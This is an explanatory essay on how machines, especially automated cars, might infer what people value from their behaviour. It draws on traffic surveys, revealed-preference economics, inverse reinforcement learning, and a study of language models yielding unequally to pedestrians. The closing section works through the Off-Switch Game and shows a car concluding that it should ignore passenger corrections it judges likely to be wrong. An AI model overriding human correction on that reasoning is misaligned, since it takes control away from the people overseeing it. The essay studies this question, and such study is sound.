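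### Acts that drivers condemn and admit to

Larger surveys compare what drivers think of risky behaviour with what they admit to doing. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,699 American drivers by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs.

| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Think people important to them would disapprove | Did it in the past 30 days |
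|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a text or email on a phone | 91% | 94% | 38% |
| Typing a text or email on a phone | 93% | 94% | 28% |
| Running a red light when they could have stopped safely | 78% | 95% | 28% |
| Driving while struggling to keep their eyes open | 95% | 98% | 20% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |

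For some acts, these percentages imply that some drivers do what they themselves call dangerous. If 93 percent of drivers call typing dangerous and 28 percent have done it, at least 21 percent must belong to both groups. At least three-quarters of those who drove while struggling to stay awake also considered it very or extremely dangerous. For freeway speeding, however, the 48 percent who call it dangerous and the 48 percent who did it could be entirely separate groups, so many speeding drivers may see nothing wrong with it.

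The answers about frequency also help separate lapses from habits. More than half of the drivers who ran a red light did so only once in the month, while most of those who read messages did so several times. Random error is probably a better explanation for running red lights than for reading messages.

Stated opinions have problems too. People may hide behaviour that embarrasses them, as Zhang and Steinbach acknowledge, or give answers they think sound responsible. They also judge themselves kindly. About 78 percent of respondents said they drive more safely than others, and 1 percent said less safely. Yet 18 percent reported that drivers in their neighbourhood hardly ever or never come to a complete stop at stop signs, and only 17 percent said drivers always do.

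How people answer a question about speeding also depends on what they count as speeding. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 58 drivers and surveyed more than 16,000. Many in the discussions considered about 10 mph over the limit acceptable. According to AAA Oregon's *New AAA Research looks at growing acceptance of speeding* (2026), 55 percent of drivers in the survey said they never or rarely speed. Some of them may regularly exceed the limit by an amount they don't regard as speeding.

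People also want more caution from others than from themselves. Steinbach and colleagues asked drivers about technology that warns them about the speed limit or stops the car from exceeding it. Between nearly a quarter and more than half would accept it in their own car, depending on how strictly it worked. Acceptance was higher for the cars of certain other people, including young drivers, old drivers and convicted offenders. Also, most people asked about automated cars have never ridden in one, so someone who asks for a very cautious car might change their mind after ten minutes behind a cyclist.

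### What a choice reveals

Economists have long distrusted what people say they value and relied on their choices instead. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior, later known as revealed preference, that did not require knowing consumers' feelings. If someone buys apples when they could have afforded pears, they reveal a preference for apples. The theory requires people to choose consistently, so the same person should not buy pears on another day when they could also have afforded apples.

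IRL makes a similar inference about actions, and so does structural econometrics, a branch of economics. Rawat and Rust illustrate the economists' version with a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly changed, so past data could not directly show the effect of a lower one. A team inferred what car buyers wanted from their choices under the existing tax, then calculated how buyers would respond to different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would have left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions. An accurate model of people's behaviour is enough to predict which cars they will buy, but the claim that they would be better off also requires that their choices show what is good for them.

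Amartya Sen objected that people choose for reasons other than preferring the result. In one example, a polite guest takes an apple from a basket that holds several but leaves the last one. A driver might similarly take one of two free spaces near a shop but leave the only free space for the car behind. These choices violate Samuelson's consistency condition, though they make sense to anyone who knows the rule of politeness. Sen also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act out of commitment, against their own advantage. A driver who stops at an empty junction out of duty may gain nothing by it, but an observer who treats every choice as a preference would conclude that the driver enjoys stopping.

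Another of Sen's arguments explains how drivers can speed and sincerely support speed cameras. Suppose ten people live on a street, and each gains 1 by speeding along it but lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.2. Each resident does better by speeding, whatever the neighbours do. But if all ten speed, each ends up with $1 - 9\times0.2 = -0.8$, worse than the 0 they would get if nobody did. Their driving therefore reveals what each would do alone but not which rule they want for everyone, which they express in their votes. If ten cars each acted on the preference revealed by their owner's driving, all ten would speed, which is the outcome every owner wants to avoid.

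Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that people's choices can show what is good for them even though people make mistakes. The economist has to state what kinds of mistake are possible and then look for choices that expose them. Bets can do this because nearly everyone prefers to win. Suppose a driver thinks that rolling through a stop sign leads to a crash once in 10,000 times, when the true rate is once in 1,000. A ticket that pays 1,000 dollars if the driver's next rolling stop ends in a crash is worth a dollar on average, but this driver would pay only about ten cents for it. The low price suggests that the driver is wrong about the danger rather than indifferent to crashing. This inference needs a normative assumption, that the driver wants the money equally whether or not there is a crash, but that is easier to defend than assuming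 drivers are right about risk.

### Why someone drives at 80

A driver who does 80 mph where the limit is 70 saves about three minutes over 30 miles. Several different goals or mistakes could explain the speeding, and a machine that served the driver would behave differently depending on which one did.

| Why the driver does 80 | What a machine serving this driver would do |
|---|---|
| Wants to arrive sooner | Save time, by speeding if nothing else counted |
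| Underestimates the danger | Choose the speed the driver would choose if they knew the true risk |
| Keeps pace with other cars | Match the traffic, and slow to 70 when the road is empty |
| Enjoys driving fast | Drive at 70, because a passenger gets little of that enjoyment |
| Ignores the danger to others | Drive at 80, unless its designers also count other people's interests |

American drivers give several of these reasons. In the August 2026 survey, 31 percent said they speed to get around slower drivers, 25 percent to arrive sooner and 21 percent to avoid holding up traffic, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*. About half agreed that they are safer driving with the flow of traffic than obeying the speed limit. In Steinbach and colleagues' group discussions, drivers also described the satisfaction of controlling a car well, and some said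 they sped up because they were bored.

Some people speed because they are bored or enjoy using their skill, and an automated car removes that reason to speed. A machine that inferred from their driving that they like traveling at 80 mph would be wrong, even though they made no mistake, because what they enjoy is doing the driving at that speed. This may also be part of the reason the students in the simulator preferred a calmer style once someone else was driving.

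More evidence could distinguish between some explanations for speeding. A driver who speeds to keep up with traffic should slow down on an empty road, and one who underestimates the danger might slow down after learning the true figures. A driver who understands the danger to others and ignores it wouldn't slow down in either case. The observer may know exactly what this driver wants, but must still decide how much weight it deserves against the safety of a child on the pavement. The observer can't learn this from recordings of the driver, because the child's interests had no influence on the driving.

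People also disagree about speeding. Steinbach and colleagues sorted drivers into five groups by their attitudes. The largest group (26 percent) thinks that both rules and context matter, and 21 percent see keeping to the limit as part of being a good person. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, another 23 percent believe that everyone speeds and that it usually doesn't matter much. The remaining groups either avoid speeding because of its risks (14 percent) or think that the driver should decide (16 percent). A single reward function fitted to all five groups would describe a compromise that few drivers hold.

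### The case for driving like people

Human driving habits have value even when they aren't optimal. Other road users have to predict what a car will do, and they predict best when it behaves like the cars they know.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in virtual reality with 50 drivers from New York City. Each participant drove up to junctions without traffic lights 12 times, and each time an automated car arrived at about the same moment. In a third of the trials, a neural network trained on recordings of pairs of human drivers decided when the car should go, based on how the participant was moving. In the other trials, the car either slowed down to let the participant go first or drove straight through.

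The drivers found the human-trained car the most familiar, most relaxing and least stressful. They hesitated most with the car that always tried to yield. It crept towards the junction at a low, constant speed, and several drivers couldn't tell whether it would let them go. They hesitated little, and about equally, with the human-trained car and the one that never yielded, so the car's decisiveness seems to have affected hesitation more than its similarity to human drivers did.

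The study gives some support to copying people, but the human-trained car was also the only one of the three whose decision to go or wait depended on what the other driver did. A car with hand-written rules for responding might have done just as well. Drivers also reacted strongly against the car that never yielded and found it stressful, even though they expected such behaviour. When the researchers asked, all but two said they recognised it from New York traffic.

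The interviews show why a car that follows only the law could confuse people. When two cars reach such a junction at the same time and at right angles, New York's driving manual gives priority to the one on the right. Only four of the 50 drivers mentioned this rule as a factor in deciding whether to yield. Forty-six mentioned who arrived first, and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning. If nearly everyone uses the same convention, a car that follows it avoids misunderstandings, even if the convention is arbitrary.

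Some habits may also reflect knowledge that isn't in the written rules. If local drivers all slow down before a bend that has no warning sign, they may know that water freezes there. A machine that discarded every departure from the written rules would lose this information. But a habit such as rolling through stop signs can also persist because the harm it causes is rare or falls on someone else, so popularity alone doesn't show that a habit reflects useful knowledge.

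A car that is much more careful than people also changes how people drive around it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises earlier findings on this. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car and followed it more closely. The researchers attributed this to drivers taking advantage of the car's caution. In a theoretical analysis, Millard-Ball predicts that if a car always yields, everyone else's best move is to go first.

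*Beyond behavioural change* examined why people follow automated cars more closely in data from Lyft. It found three contributing mechanisms, and its results suggest that smooth, uniform driving is important. If a car ahead rarely brakes without warning, following it a little more closely may not be reckless. In an online experiment with 36 drivers, Ma and Zhang (2022), *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, found that those with an aggressive or moderate style felt more anxious around automated cars than around human drivers, and were more likely to respond aggressively. These findings came from questionnaires, so they may not predict what the drivers would do on the road.

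A passenger may want a defensive car, but such a car can work less well in traffic. To make the car assertive enough to take its turn at a junction but still keep it within the speed limit, the designer would have to choose which human habits to copy.

### Common sense from language models

Some researchers hope to get this unwritten knowledge from language models rather than driving recordings. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether such models would stop equally often for different pedestrians.

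Qwen-3-VL, a model that reads images, described real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Researchers reviewed the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of gender and kept 3,157. They then added a detail about the person, such as gender, age or disability, and changed nothing else, so any difference in a model's decisions must come from the added words. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92 percent of pedestrians when the description didn't mention gender, but for only 61 percent when the pedestrian was described as female. It stopped for 10 percent of pedestrians described as paralysed. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Mistral stopped in nearly all scenes, with much smaller differences between most groups.

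Models that read images were harder to test, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues had each model label the person's characteristics and compared its decisions across those labels. Qwen-2.5-VL's decision was to stop for 7 percent of the people it labeled as having fair white skin and for none of those it labeled as having very dark skin. This comparison is weaker than the text one, since lighting or street type could affect both the label and the decision.

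The experiments show that the models treat people differently, but not that the bias came from human data, despite the paper's title. Yoldas and colleagues examined the models' answers, not their training, and left the causes to future work. Some results resemble human behaviour, but others are the opposite of it. SPHINX, another image model, stopped for 20 percent of pedestrians it classified as Black and 10 percent of those it classified as white, whereas the drivers filmed in Texas yielded less often to Black pedestrians. Qwen-3 stopped least often for women, while the Texas drivers yielded to women slightly more often than to men.

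The difference between groups could still come from human writing, since stereotypes in text need not match behaviour at crossings. But a model may also have misunderstood the scene. A description of a paralysed person about to walk across a road is puzzling, and Qwen-3 may have inferred that the person would not cross. Researchers could test whether the text is responsible by training two otherwise identical models, one without the suspect text, and checking whether the difference shrinks. Whatever the cause, removing demographic information from the description might help, because the models generally chose to stop more often without it.

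### Behaviour as evidence of values

Stuart Russell, who introduced the first IRL algorithms with Andrew Ng, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The machine would interpret behaviour as evidence of preferences without assuming that the behaviour is correct. For example, some of the Go champion Lee Sedol's moves led to defeat against a computer, but nobody should infer that Lee wanted to lose.

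The two drivers at the invented stop sign have identical records, but one prefers rolling by 1.39, while the other prefers stopping by 1 and rolls out of habit. A machine that starts by considering the two equally likely will still do so after a million recordings. If it must act at once, rolling is worth $0.5\times1.39-0.5\times1\approx0.2$ more than stopping on average. If it can first find out which driver it serves, it can expect to do about 0.7 better than by always stopping, so a reliable answer is worth about 0.5. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to ask, whereas a machine that assumed drivers are noisily rational would infer that the driver prefers rolling and would have no reason to ask.

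A machine can infer what drivers value from how they drive only if it allows for some of their behavior being habit. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. The machine can predict the person perfectly, mistakes included, but still has to work out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalized this problem. It matters most when a machine is supposed to do better than people. A car that only has to drive as well as a person can copy the person's mistakes, but a car meant to be safer has to identify those mistakes to avoid them.

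Collisions are easier to handle than the general problem IRL faces, because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad and engineers can simply write that down. This works much less well for trade-offs, such as how much delay a full stop is worth or how close a car may pass to a cyclist. People disagree about these, and recordings of their driving don't separate their goals from their habits.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target, arguing that they leave out much of what people value and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Taxi drivers already work this way. A passenger chooses the destination and may ask for a smoother ride, but can't authorize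 the driver to run a stop sign to arrive sooner.

On this view, an engineer should ask what pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and other drivers could accept from an automated car, and need not infer how much drivers value a full stop. People still have to set that standard, and they may underestimate the same risks as everyone else. But they can debate it openly and look at crash statistics, which a driver approaching a junction does not do.

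Human error also affects what a machine learns when people rank demonstrations, compare drives or correct the car. A passenger who underestimates the chance of a crash as much as the driver does may prefer a slow roll to a full stop, and the machine then learns the mistake as a preference.

Corrections need a model of error too. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues in 2016, studies when a machine should let a person stop it. Suppose a car is 90 percent sure that a lane change is worth 2 to its passenger, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is worth −2. Changing lane without asking is worth $0.9\times2-0.1\times2=1.6$ on average. If the car waits for approval from a passenger who judges wrongly with probability $e$, the value is

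$$0.9\times2(1-e)-0.1\times2e = 1.8-2e .$$

If the passenger never errs, waiting is worth 1.8, so the car should ask. If the passenger is wrong more than 10 percent of the time, the car does better, by its own estimate, to ignore them. A car that overestimates how often its passengers err would therefore override good corrections, and a car that underestimates how often they err would obey a nervous passenger who refuses a safe lane change.
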